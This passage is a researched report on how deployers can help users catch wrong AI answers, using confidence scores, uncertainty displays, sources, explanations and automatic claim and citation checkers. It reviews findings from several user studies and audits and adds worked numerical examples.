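Developers can improve a raw score by comparing it with answers already known to be right or wrong. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. To be useful, a label also has to separate wrong answers from right ones. A model that is right on 90% of questions could give every answer a score of 90%, which would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

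No certainty score flags every wrong answer, because models make some mistakes with great certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can happen even when a model has the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) reports that between 9% and 43% of models' errors on facts they knew came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the way of measuring certainty. Right answers tended to have higher certainty than wrong ones, so the scores do help to tell them apart. But many right answers had low certainty, so putting warnings on more answers to catch more errors also produces more false alarms.

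In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the hallucination problem to training and tests that reward guessing. A provider can change those rewards, but a deployer usually has to work with the confidence scores the model produces. The deployer can also use a program that compares answers with sources and flags possible errors, which doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

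### Scores for answers, steps and words

People respond to a confidence score whether or not it is accurate. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults who used AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. One wrong answer said to water a snake plant every day. Some screenshots indicated high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right. High confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. The difference between wrong answers (3.62) and right ones (3.77) was almost the same size. The effect of confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so high confidence made wrong answers more believable too.

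These effects are small, and the experiment measured people's opinions of a screenshot rather than whether they checked the answer. Participants also didn't use the scores repeatedly, which might have taught them how far to trust one. But interviews with eight AI users, done before the experiment, suggest why a high score could reduce checking. Some thought "85% confident" meant an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate. One thought the AI had already verified any answer it was very confident in, and said "So I wouldn't need to do that". Most of the eight preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact, but that exactness is of little use if people misunderstand what the percentage measures.

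Some parts of a long answer can be more reliable than others, which is a reason to score them separately. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio and colleagues compared uncertainty scores at three levels of detail. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no scores. Another saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. The fourth saw the answer's words shaded according to their token probabilities.

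The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. This is possible because every question had two possible answers and the AI got exactly half the questions wrong.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wrong AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 67.4% | 65.7% | about 52% |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | about 54% |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | about 52% |
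| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | about 58% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences could be due to chance. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI significantly more often, although a warning is meant to make people more cautious. The researchers suggest that the highlights reassured people about the rest of the text.

By contrast, people shown a diagram with scores for reasoning steps clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those without scores, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They seem to have treated the diagram as a check, although it contained only the model's ratings of its own reasoning. They did not finish significantly faster, so they may have spent the time saved on sources reading the diagram.

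Their accuracy hardly changed even though they checked less, perhaps because checking hadn't helped much. One participant described carefully verifying answers by web search and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. On easier questions, which a source would settle, the same drop in checking could do more harm.

The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word highlights used token probabilities, while the other two displays used scores the model generated for its own output, and a diagram takes more effort to read than a bar. The experiment therefore can't show that word-level scores are worse than step-level scores in general. The researchers also left the model's overconfidence largely uncorrected, to match what people see in practice, so better scores might have produced better results.

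A tool can also skip the reliable parts and point only to the riskiest ones. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with 18 people, who prepared two long AI answers for a teammate and could make only five checks on each. For one answer, the tool labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. For the other, it listed the most doubtful passages in order, explained what was doubtful and suggested how to check it. To estimate whether each passage was true, the tool applied a formula to its token probabilities. The formula had been trained on 7,059 passages that an AI judge had checked by web search.

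With the list, people used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 when every sentence had a label. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly, compared with 62.5%, but the group was so small that this difference could be due to chance. A short list seems to help people choose what to check more than it helps them judge it correctly. The explanations and suggestions may account for part of the benefit. The researchers also avoided answers with almost no errors, so there were plenty of errors to list. In a more reliable answer, a tool that always listed five passages would often list five correct ones.

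### How many errors a label stops

Whether a label reduces errors depends on how many wrong answers it marks and how it changes users' checking. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Without labels, users check 30% of answers and spot the error in 80% of the wrong ones they check. They catch 24 errors (100 × 0.3 × 0.8) and miss the other 76.

Suppose the deployer adds a label that marks 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Users check 70% of marked answers but 15% of unmarked ones, so they check 42 of the 60 wrong answers that are marked and 6 of the 40 that aren't. They find 80% of those 48 errors, or about 38. About 62 errors now get through, and users do slightly less checking than before.

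The table shows how easily that benefit can disappear. All the numbers are invented.

| Label | Answers marked | Checks | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 76 |
| Marks 60% of wrong and 20% of right answers | 240 | 282 | 62 |
| The same, but users check only 40% of marked answers | 240 | 210 | 76 |
| Marks 25% of wrong and 20% of right answers | 205 | 263 | 77 |
| Marks 80% of wrong and 50% of right answers | 530 | 442 | 53 |

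The label that marks only a quarter of the wrong answers is slightly worse than no label, because it draws checks away from the 75 wrong answers it misses. To find the break-even point, let *h* be the share of wrong answers that the label marks, *v* the chance that users check an answer when there are no labels, and *v*₁ and *v*₀ the chances that they check marked and unmarked answers. If the detection rate stays the same, the label reduces uncaught errors when

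*h* × *v*₁ + (1 − *h*) × *v*₀ > *v*

In the example, the label has to mark more than 27% of wrong answers. The share of right answers it marks isn't in the formula, but it affects how much work the label creates and whether people keep taking it seriously. Even with the good label, 180 of the 240 marked answers are right, so three in four marks are false alarms. If users tire of false alarms and check only 40% of marked answers, they save time but let through as many errors as they would with no label.

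Marking more than half of all answers reduces uncaught errors to 53, but only if users still check 70% of the marked answers. Few people are likely to check that many. Some will instead reject marked answers without checking them, which stops the errors but also discards many right answers. A label with many false alarms can therefore cause as much underreliance as the overreliance it prevents.

The calculation also holds *d* at 0.8. If *d* were 0.3, roughly the physicians' rate, the good label would reduce uncaught errors only from 91 to about 86.

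### When an unmarked answer looks safe

In the example, even the good label leaves 40 wrong answers unmarked. Users miss 35 of these, which is more than half of the 62 errors they miss in total. If users had kept checking 30% of unmarked answers, they would have missed 57 errors instead of 62, but they would have made 114 more checks.

It makes sense to check unmarked answers less, since only about 5% of them are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. But people may read "no warning" as "correct". With the poor label, more than 9% of unmarked answers are wrong, nearly the same rate as for all answers, and users can't tell a good label from a poor one by looking at it.

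When some items carry warnings, people believe the items without warnings more than they should, which psychologists call the *implied truth effect*. A participant in a test of *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights dubious reasoning on web pages, raised this concern about text the tool didn't highlight. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that labels on AI-generated images made people more susceptible to misinformation that used ordinary, unlabelled images. The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, apparently because some took the label to mean the claim was false. Earlier research on labelled headlines found no such spillover, so the effect may depend on the kind of content.

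The most direct evidence on AI answers is more reassuring. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw hedges on some answers don't seem to have checked the unhedged ones less. They reported searching the web for 23.0% of unhedged answers if the hedges elsewhere were in the first person and 19.2% if they were impersonal, compared with 19.1% among people who never saw a hedge. When the unhedged answer was wrong, the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right and the impersonal group 32.8%, compared with 33.0% in the group without hedges.

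But that comparison was exploratory, and eight questions may not be enough for people to start relying on the hedges. One participant described the risky habit: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." The higher agreement with highlighted words in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* also fits the idea that unhighlighted text looks safe, though that experiment didn't test it separately. The drop from 30% to 15% in the example may be too pessimistic for a new tool, and nobody has measured what happens after months of use.

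A "high confidence" label adds a claim that the answer is probably right. Warren and colleagues found that when people learned an answer was wrong, their trust fell further if the answer had come with high confidence. They suggest erring on the side of caution, because a low score on a right answer seems to do less harm than a high score on a wrong one. A deployer could therefore label only doubtful answers, provided that the warnings are rare enough for people to act on them.

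The deployer could also say what the label misses. A note such as "this warning catches about 6 in 10 wrong answers" would at least correct the belief that unmarked text has passed a test, although readers might stop noticing it, as they do with other permanent notices. *Iffy-Or-Not* discusses another option, which is to let people read the text before the highlights appear. They would then have looked at the unmarked parts too, but they may already have made up their minds and resist correction.

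## Showing users the sources

A warning that an answer may be wrong gives users nothing to check it against. A deployer can instead put evidence beside the answer: a link, the full document, a few passages that software has picked out of it, or an AI's argument that the answer is right. In each case, the user still judges the answer. All four are meant to reduce the effort a check takes, *c*, but their effect on the detection rate, *d*, varies much more.

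### Full documents, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of Australia's national science agency, compared three of these. They recruited 162 Americans online and showed them facts that an AI had extracted from three popular articles about endangered animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, had made no mistakes, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong answers, such as Alberta, Canada, for the location of a study in Scotland.

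One group of 54 could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by the same model. The second and third groups did not have the article. The times in the table cover only correct judgements.

| Support | Time per judgement | Judged correctly | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Right answers rejected (calculated) |
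|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% | about 2% |

The last two columns are calculations from the published averages. Let *a* be the share of all answers that people accepted, *A* the share they judged correctly, and *w* the share of wrong answers they accepted. With 30% of answers wrong, the right answers they accepted make up *a* − 0.3*w* of the total, and the wrong answers they rejected make up 0.3(1 − *w*). Adding these gives *A*, so

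*w* = (*a* − *A* + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%. The result is approximate because the researchers set the 30% as an average. They also compared the groups directly on wrong answers, and people with explanations spotted significantly fewer than either other group.

This is hard to see from overall accuracy, because the three groups are within five percentage points of each other and the difference could be due to chance. People with explanations accepted far more wrong answers but rejected hardly any right ones, and the two effects nearly cancel out. A deployer who looked only at speed and accuracy might choose the explanations, and users would then accept more than twice as many wrong answers as they would with the full document.

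Accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rare. Suppose the same percentages held for 1,000 answers of which 50 were wrong:

| Support | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 13 | 87 | 90% |
| Passages | 10 | 151 | 84% |
| AI explanation | 30 | 18 | 95% |

The explanation now has the best accuracy and the most uncaught errors. Someone who accepted every answer without looking would also score 95%.

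The best choice depends on how long it takes to replace a right answer that the user rejected by mistake. If an uncaught error wastes 200 minutes, as in the earlier examples, the full document is better than the explanation when replacement takes less than about 43 minutes. Passages are better than the full document only when replacement takes less than about 14 minutes. These thresholds include the difference in reading time, but people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

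### What the explanations were for

The explanations did badly partly because of how the researchers produced them. They prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not it was, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. People therefore had good reason to mistake a defence of the answer for an independent check. Despite the prompt, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model that followed the prompt more closely might have misled people more often.

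The experiment is strong evidence against asking a model to defend an answer and presenting that defense as a check. Its results apply less to explanations that lay out evidence without recommending a verdict. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that give the case for and against an answer. In other experiments, such explanations have reduced overreliance but not eliminated it.

Participants didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the passages or articles. But they trusted the AI that produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-document group and 4.3 in the passage group. A deployer who asks users only whether they trust the explanations could miss this effect.

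Passages worked best for simple answers. For questions that one paragraph can settle, such as where a study took place, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For answers that combined material from across the article, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the full document were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. The passage group accepted fewer of these answers than the full-document group, perhaps because people rejected claims that the three paragraphs didn't confirm. Passages are also a poor way to find omissions, since the missing point may be in a paragraph that the software didn't pick.

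The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and professional readers might be harder to persuade. The researchers also left out data from people who didn't open the evidence they were given, so the results describe people who look at the evidence, which many users of a real product don't do.

### Links, and explanations that contradict themselves

Most chatbots offer links, which take more work to use than a passage on the screen. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which had the same lead researcher as the earlier experiment on hedges. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation written by GPT-4o, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could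 open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants found the wrong answers more believable. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation reversed most of the drop in wrong answers accepted.

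A deployer might still want both links and explanations. If these percentages held for 1,000 answers of which 50 were wrong, adding explanations to links would lead people to accept about 62 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. That is an improvement unless an uncaught error does more than about 14 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, which it easily could in medicine or law.

Explanations can also reveal an error. Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People still accepted 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations, so software that highlighted the contradictions might help. Models that write more consistent explanations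 will give readers fewer contradictions to notice.

### How often people open a source

In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, although four of their eight answers included links. Another 45 opened at least one link in each of those four answers. Participants were no more likely to open a link when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compared nine chatbots as they were in July 2025. The researchers asked 12 undergraduates to study each chatbot's answers and evaluate their accuracy, without mentioning references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but they rarely opened sources even though their task was to judge accuracy.

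The number of references may be part of the problem. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 per answer, and Claude always gave 10. A user who doubts one figure has to guess which page contains it. The greater use of hovering suggests that people prefer a quick preview to leaving the conversation, and a deployer could put the relevant sentence in that preview.

Access to a search engine doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They could look anything up, but many still accepted wrong answers. Some participants checked whatever the chatbot told them, and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on their existing opinion of chatbots than on the answer they were given.

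People who consulted a second AI were more accurate in that experiment, but those who used ordinary web search were not. The result may overstate the value of a second AI because the researchers had planted the wrong answers. There was no particular reason for another model to repeat those, but two models can make the same mistake on their own.

More encouragingly, most of the 1,000 American AI users surveyed by Warren and colleagues said they verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting the sources. Interviewees considered sources very important but complained about the effort of checking them. In the researchers' screenshot experiment, showing sources had only a small effect on people's opinion of an answer, and that effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right.

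The share of people who read the evidence can matter more than its format. Suppose a quarter of users read the passages and catch 81% of the wrong answers, as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, while the rest accept everything. Users would then accept about 80% of wrong answers. Giving the same readers the full document instead would raise that only to about 82%. If the deployer displayed the passage without a click and 60% of users read it, the figure would fall to about 52%. Other parts of the screen can reduce reading, as when the scores for reasoning steps led people to open fewer links. A link is also of little help to someone who can't find a source in a language they read.

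### What people reply to an answer

Experiments tell participants what to work on, so they may not reflect ordinary use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 real exchanges, each consisting of an AI's answer and the user's next message. They came from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, recorded up to 2025. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

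The researchers used an AI model to sort these replies into three groups. *Accepting* meant carrying on without visibly questioning the answer. *Checking* meant asking for evidence or confirmation, such as "What is your source?" *Challenging* meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of cases and accepted it in the other 71.3%.

The 28.7% isn't the share of answers that people verify, because the records leave out answers that got no reply and don't show whether someone clicked a link or looked elsewhere. When a user asks "Are you sure?", the same system that made the claim answers, so this check may not catch any errors.

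The answers often sounded better sourced than they were. Of the 368,644 answers, 31.9% referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The ratio was about 24 to 1, or 16 to 1 after correcting for the detector's false matches. The gap was probably smaller on users' screens, because saved conversations can lose their links. About 40% of Perplexity answers with citation-like wording had no source in the saved record. Even so, answers that appealed to authority were hardly more likely than others to include a web address. If an answer mentions "the agency's official notice" without linking to it, the user has to find the notice.

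Most features of an answer were associated with both more checking and more challenging. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to challenging was 6% higher, and 26% higher in conversations that began with a request for technical help. In conversations that began as a search for information, refusals were associated with a lower ratio. Answers with web addresses also drew more questions and objections than answers without them, perhaps because users who already had doubts had asked for links.

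Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). The 28.7% average therefore includes both people who question nearly every answer and people who question almost none. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* varied in much the same way.

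### Evidence attached to each claim

A more ambitious design ties each claim to its own evidence, so the user doesn't have to search a page for it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such a design for analysing visits to online shops. In one example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of South African mobile shoppers abandon their carts. When the user hovers over the figure, a panel shows which visits the AI counted and how it calculated the figure: 67.3% put something in a cart and 36% reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points.

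The researchers tested the panels in two experiments with 90 people each, comparing them with program code and with no explanation. In the first, where every claim was correct, people with panels rated the claims as more accurate than people with no explanation did. In the second, which included errors, people with panels rated the wrong claims as less accurate than either other group. Unlike the explanations in the study by Irons and colleagues, these panels showed the steps behind a number instead of an argument for it, so a reader could notice that the AI counted the wrong visitors. The experiments measured ratings, not whether people went on to use the wrong figures. Most text answers have no calculation to display.

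*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for scientific papers. Its interface splits an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one with evidence from the papers. It marks unsupported claims and lists relevant points in the papers that the answer leaves out. But in tests, the software that extracts the claims recovered only 62% of the reference claims in one dataset and 88% in another, so the list of missing points may be incomplete.

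Twenty-six researchers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts about papers on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface that had clickable source passages. They trusted the AI less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22). But they kept about the same amount of the AI's wording, scoring 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it on a scale where 1 means no changes.

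Over half of the participants mentioned time pressure, since the researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the screen cluttered, and PaperTrail scored lower for usability. It might do better with practised users and more time.

The measure of reliance also has a weakness because it counts changed words. Correcting a Mars crew size from 50 to 36 would barely affect it, while rewriting a clumsy but accurate paragraph would affect it a lot. Detailed evidence didn't lead to more editing in the study, but people who saw it may still have removed more errors.

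### Friendly answers and a button to verify them

An AI's conversational style can work against the evidence beside its answer. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a health question to an AI assistant that gave false information. The assistant was either more or less conversational. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims. One such claim, according to the university's account of the study, was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The conversational style seems to have made people forget their usual reservations about machines.

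The Decision to Verify experiment also compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one, and people agreed more with the warm one when it was wrong. A deployer who adds sources and makes the assistant friendlier in the same update could therefore lose some of the benefit of the sources, and wouldn't learn which change had which effect.

Liao and Sundar also varied how people could verify an answer. Some had no way to do so, some saw only a small warning icon, some could press a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and some had to press it before continuing. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, which nearly half did when it was optional. People clicked on sources far less often in the comparison of nine chatbots, perhaps because pressing one button for a verdict is less work than reading a list of pages. The participants also thought they were helping to test a new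 product, which may have made them more willing to try its features.

People who choose to press such a button may already be more sceptical, so the optional version can't show how much of the difference the button caused. Because all the information in the experiment was false, a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. The study also measured how credible people found the information, not whether they would act on it.

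### Whether unread citations help

Defenders of citations can argue that the low click rates don't matter much. A model that has to cite its sources may make fewer errors, and if a few people check the citations, everyone else may benefit. Links may even make readers who don't click them think harder.

There is little evidence that asking a model for citations makes its answers more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models, all instructed to cite their sources when answering questions about the news. The share of answers with at least one web address ranged from 84.7% for Gemini 3 Pro to 98.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, but accuracy did not rise with the citation rate. Because all the models had the same instruction, the comparison can't show how accurate each would have been without it.

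*Sources of Truth* (2026) compares answers to mental health questions with and without a request for sources. Adding "List your Sources" raised the average number of citations from 16.6 to 19.9, almost entirely because ChatGPT gave more. No type of source gained or lost much more than two percentage points in its share of citations. The request seems to have lengthened the lists more than it improved the research. The audit didn't count wrong answers, so a direct test of whether the request improves accuracy would still need to compare error rates. Searching for documents before answering may well make a model more accurate, but it would do so even if the deployer hid the links.

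A stronger argument for showing sources is that people other than the user can check them. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected real questions, the answers of ten models and the pages they cited. It scored whether each page suited the question, was an appropriate source and was reported faithfully in the answer. Up to 90% of users received at least one misleading citation. The share of citations that were misleading could be much lower, since if one in five were, 89% of answers with ten citations would contain at least one. This audit was possible only because the answers came with sources.

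An audit finds problems after people have read the answers. It helps later users only if the provider or deployer acts on it, and it can't help someone who has already used a wrong dose or filed a false claim. Citations help when an answer reaches people other than the person who asked, because a manager or an opposing lawyer who receives it can start checking from the cited page.

When Theta was wrong in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link, 24.2% if they had links but opened none, and 19.5% if they had no links. Unread links may have helped a little, but people who open links differ from people who don't, and the group without links included both. Participants who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

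When a wrong answer came without an explanation, however, adding links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 47.1%. Some participants said that the presence of sources made an answer more credible, which could do harm when the sources don't support it. A deployer who expects readers not to open the links therefore needs another person or a program to check that each citation exists and supports its claim.

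## Checking answers automatically against sources

Few users open the sources behind an answer, but a program can compare every claim and citation with them. This *automatic check* takes none of the user's time until it reports a mismatch, and it gives a novice the same help as an expert. But the checker is usually an AI model too, so it misses some errors and reports some that don't exist.

### From an answer to a verdict on each claim

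Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built a checker, used it on answers to 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, and audited it by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote each answer from memory in six or seven sentences. It was instructed not to hedge, because a checker can let vague wording through.

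A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split the answer into claims that each stated one fact. It set aside claims about the individual patient, which no guideline can confirm. For each remaining claim, a search program retrieved the five closest passages from the guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini compared the claim with those passages and marked it supported, refuted or unverifiable, with a one-line reason. GPT-5.4 rewrote any refuted claims, and the new answer went through the same check, for up to three rounds.

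One answer put the threshold for atrial high-rate episodes, which are bursts of rapid beating in the heart's upper chambers, at 175 beats per minute, but the guideline puts it at 170. Once the answer is split into separate claims, the search should find the passage that gives 170, the checker should mark the threshold claim refuted, and GPT-5.4 should correct the number. Instead, the checker accepted the claim in two different answers, so GPT-5.4 was not prompted to correct it. Masimov and colleagues think a simpler program that compares numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five accepted errors they found.

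After the checker gives a verdict on each claim, the deployer can pass the claim, flag it for a person, have a model correct it, or block it. A person must still check flagged claims. Blocking stops errors but also removes any correct claims that the checker wrongly refuted. Correction needs no human, but it can turn a right claim into a wrong one. The deployer also needs a rule for unverifiable claims. The cardiology system let them through, which would be risky for a claim about a drug dose.

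### How often the checker is wrong

Masimov and colleagues ran the checker with four ways of dividing and searching the guidelines, three times each. It raised 606 flags in the first round of checks, and they examined every one. One of the researchers, a practising physician, confirmed the flags they classed as true hallucinations.

| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline (true hallucination) | 284 | 47% |
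| The claim agreed with the guideline (checker error) | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The checker wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of correct claims. But correct claims so outnumbered wrong ones that these mistakes made up 39% of its flags.

To estimate how many errors the checker missed, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five errors. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims contained errors, or about 452 missed errors. The checker had caught 284, so it detected roughly 39% of errors, though the sample was small and the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 75%. The 39% estimate is slightly higher than the share of planted errors the physicians caught in messages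 to patients. The check cost less than two cents per answer.

The paper's headline error rate of 1.7% (32 of 1,920 final answers) counts only the genuine errors that the checker was still flagging at the end. If the 452 missed errors were spread at random, about a fifth of the answers would contain at least one.

Correction also introduced some errors. Of the 49 genuine errors that the checker still flagged in final answers, 17 came from the rewriting. The 235 checker errors came from 75 distinct claims, 15 of which were correct until GPT-5.4 changed them because the checker had wrongly flagged them.

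Agreement between the four search methods gives some idea of which flags to believe. Claims that all four flagged were hallucinations 56.4% of the time, compared with 26% for claims that only one flagged. But acting only on unanimous flags would keep just 31 of the 59 distinct hallucinations. The share of flags that were right rose slightly, from 44.7% to 50.6%, when the program searched single recommendations from the relevant section instead of whole tables from all four guidelines. To search this way, the system has to identify which section a question belongs to.

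Masimov and colleagues also recommend running the whole process three times, because one run found 36% to 41% of the distinct hallucinations and three runs together found 71% to 80%. But each run began with a newly written answer, so some of the errors a run missed may not have been in its answer. Checking one answer three times would probably help less.

### Testing whether a citation exists

Testing whether a cited work exists is easier, because a program only has to find one record and compare a few details. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, describe a program that does this in three steps. It searches for the work in scholarly databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex, and then on the web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the citation with the closest record and scores the match from 0 to 10. Finally, the program uses fixed thresholds to reach a verdict. A score of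 7.25 or more means an exact match, a score from 1.25 up to 7.25 means a real work with wrong details, and anything lower means a fabrication.

One test citation for a paper by Ribeiro on dark energy had the wrong year and one wrong digit in its link. A search for the title leads to the real paper, from 2019. The scoring guide suggests a 6 or 7 for small errors like these, so the program should report that the work is real but some details are wrong. The program has a second check for citations that pair an invented title with a real link, which might otherwise pass because the link works.

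The researchers set the thresholds on 190 citations and tested the program on another 792. It gave the right verdict on 88.9%, compared with 83.2% for the best AI model that searched the web directly. It was very good at spotting fabrications but weaker at telling exact citations from slightly wrong ones. The search took an average of 8.7 seconds per citation, so a brief with 25 citations would take about four minutes, plus scoring time. All the citations came from physics, a well-indexed field, and the researchers warn that the program may be less effective where indexing is poor. The program also doesn't test whether the cited work supports the claim.

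About a third of the test citations were fabricated, but fabrications are far rarer in published papers. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar program on 2.2 million citations from 56,381 computer science papers. It flagged 2,530 of them, or about one in a thousand, and 16 research assistants took about a month to review the flags. They found that 739 of the flagged citations were invalid, 1,301 were valid, and 490 pointed to non-academic sources such as websites, so only 29% of the flags were right.

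The assistants also reviewed 400 citations that had passed and found no invalid ones. With a sample of that size, the true rate of invalid citations among those that passed could still be about 0.75%, which would mean more than 16,000 invalid citations had passed.

Asking a chatbot whether a citation is real is a poor substitute for a search program. Xu and colleagues gave 100 citations, half of them invalid, to 13 models released in 2024 and 2025. Even with web search switched on, the models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

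### When to use a citation checker

Later models do better but differ widely in how many real citations they flag. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on reference-list entries with 14 kinds of error, such as real authors paired with an invented title. The last column of the table is calculated for a batch in which 2% of citations are wrong, a rate they consider realistic for conference submissions.

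| Checker | Wrong citations found | Real citations flagged | Flags that are right, at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the identifier only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

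The researchers treat the last row's results, which are by far the best, as an upper limit because they developed that combination's rule-based program alongside the test. Database searches helped GPT-5.1 find more wrong citations, but it tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it, even though real papers are often missing from one database. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger recommend flagging a citation only if several databases lack it or a record contradicts it, and sending less certain cases to a person.

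They regard the false alarm rate as the main test of whether a checker is usable, because people have to review every flag. How much this matters depends on the size of the job. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lawyer filing 25 genuine citations would get about four false alarms, which are worth reviewing to catch most fabrications before a judge does. A conference with 500,000 citations would get nearly 79,000. The conference might prefer a checker that misses more fabrications but rarely flags a real paper.

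New publications are harder to check. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because they were too recent for its training data. In a smaller test, changing the wording of the instructions moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so a deployer can't rely on a published rate without testing its own version.

### How much people still have to review

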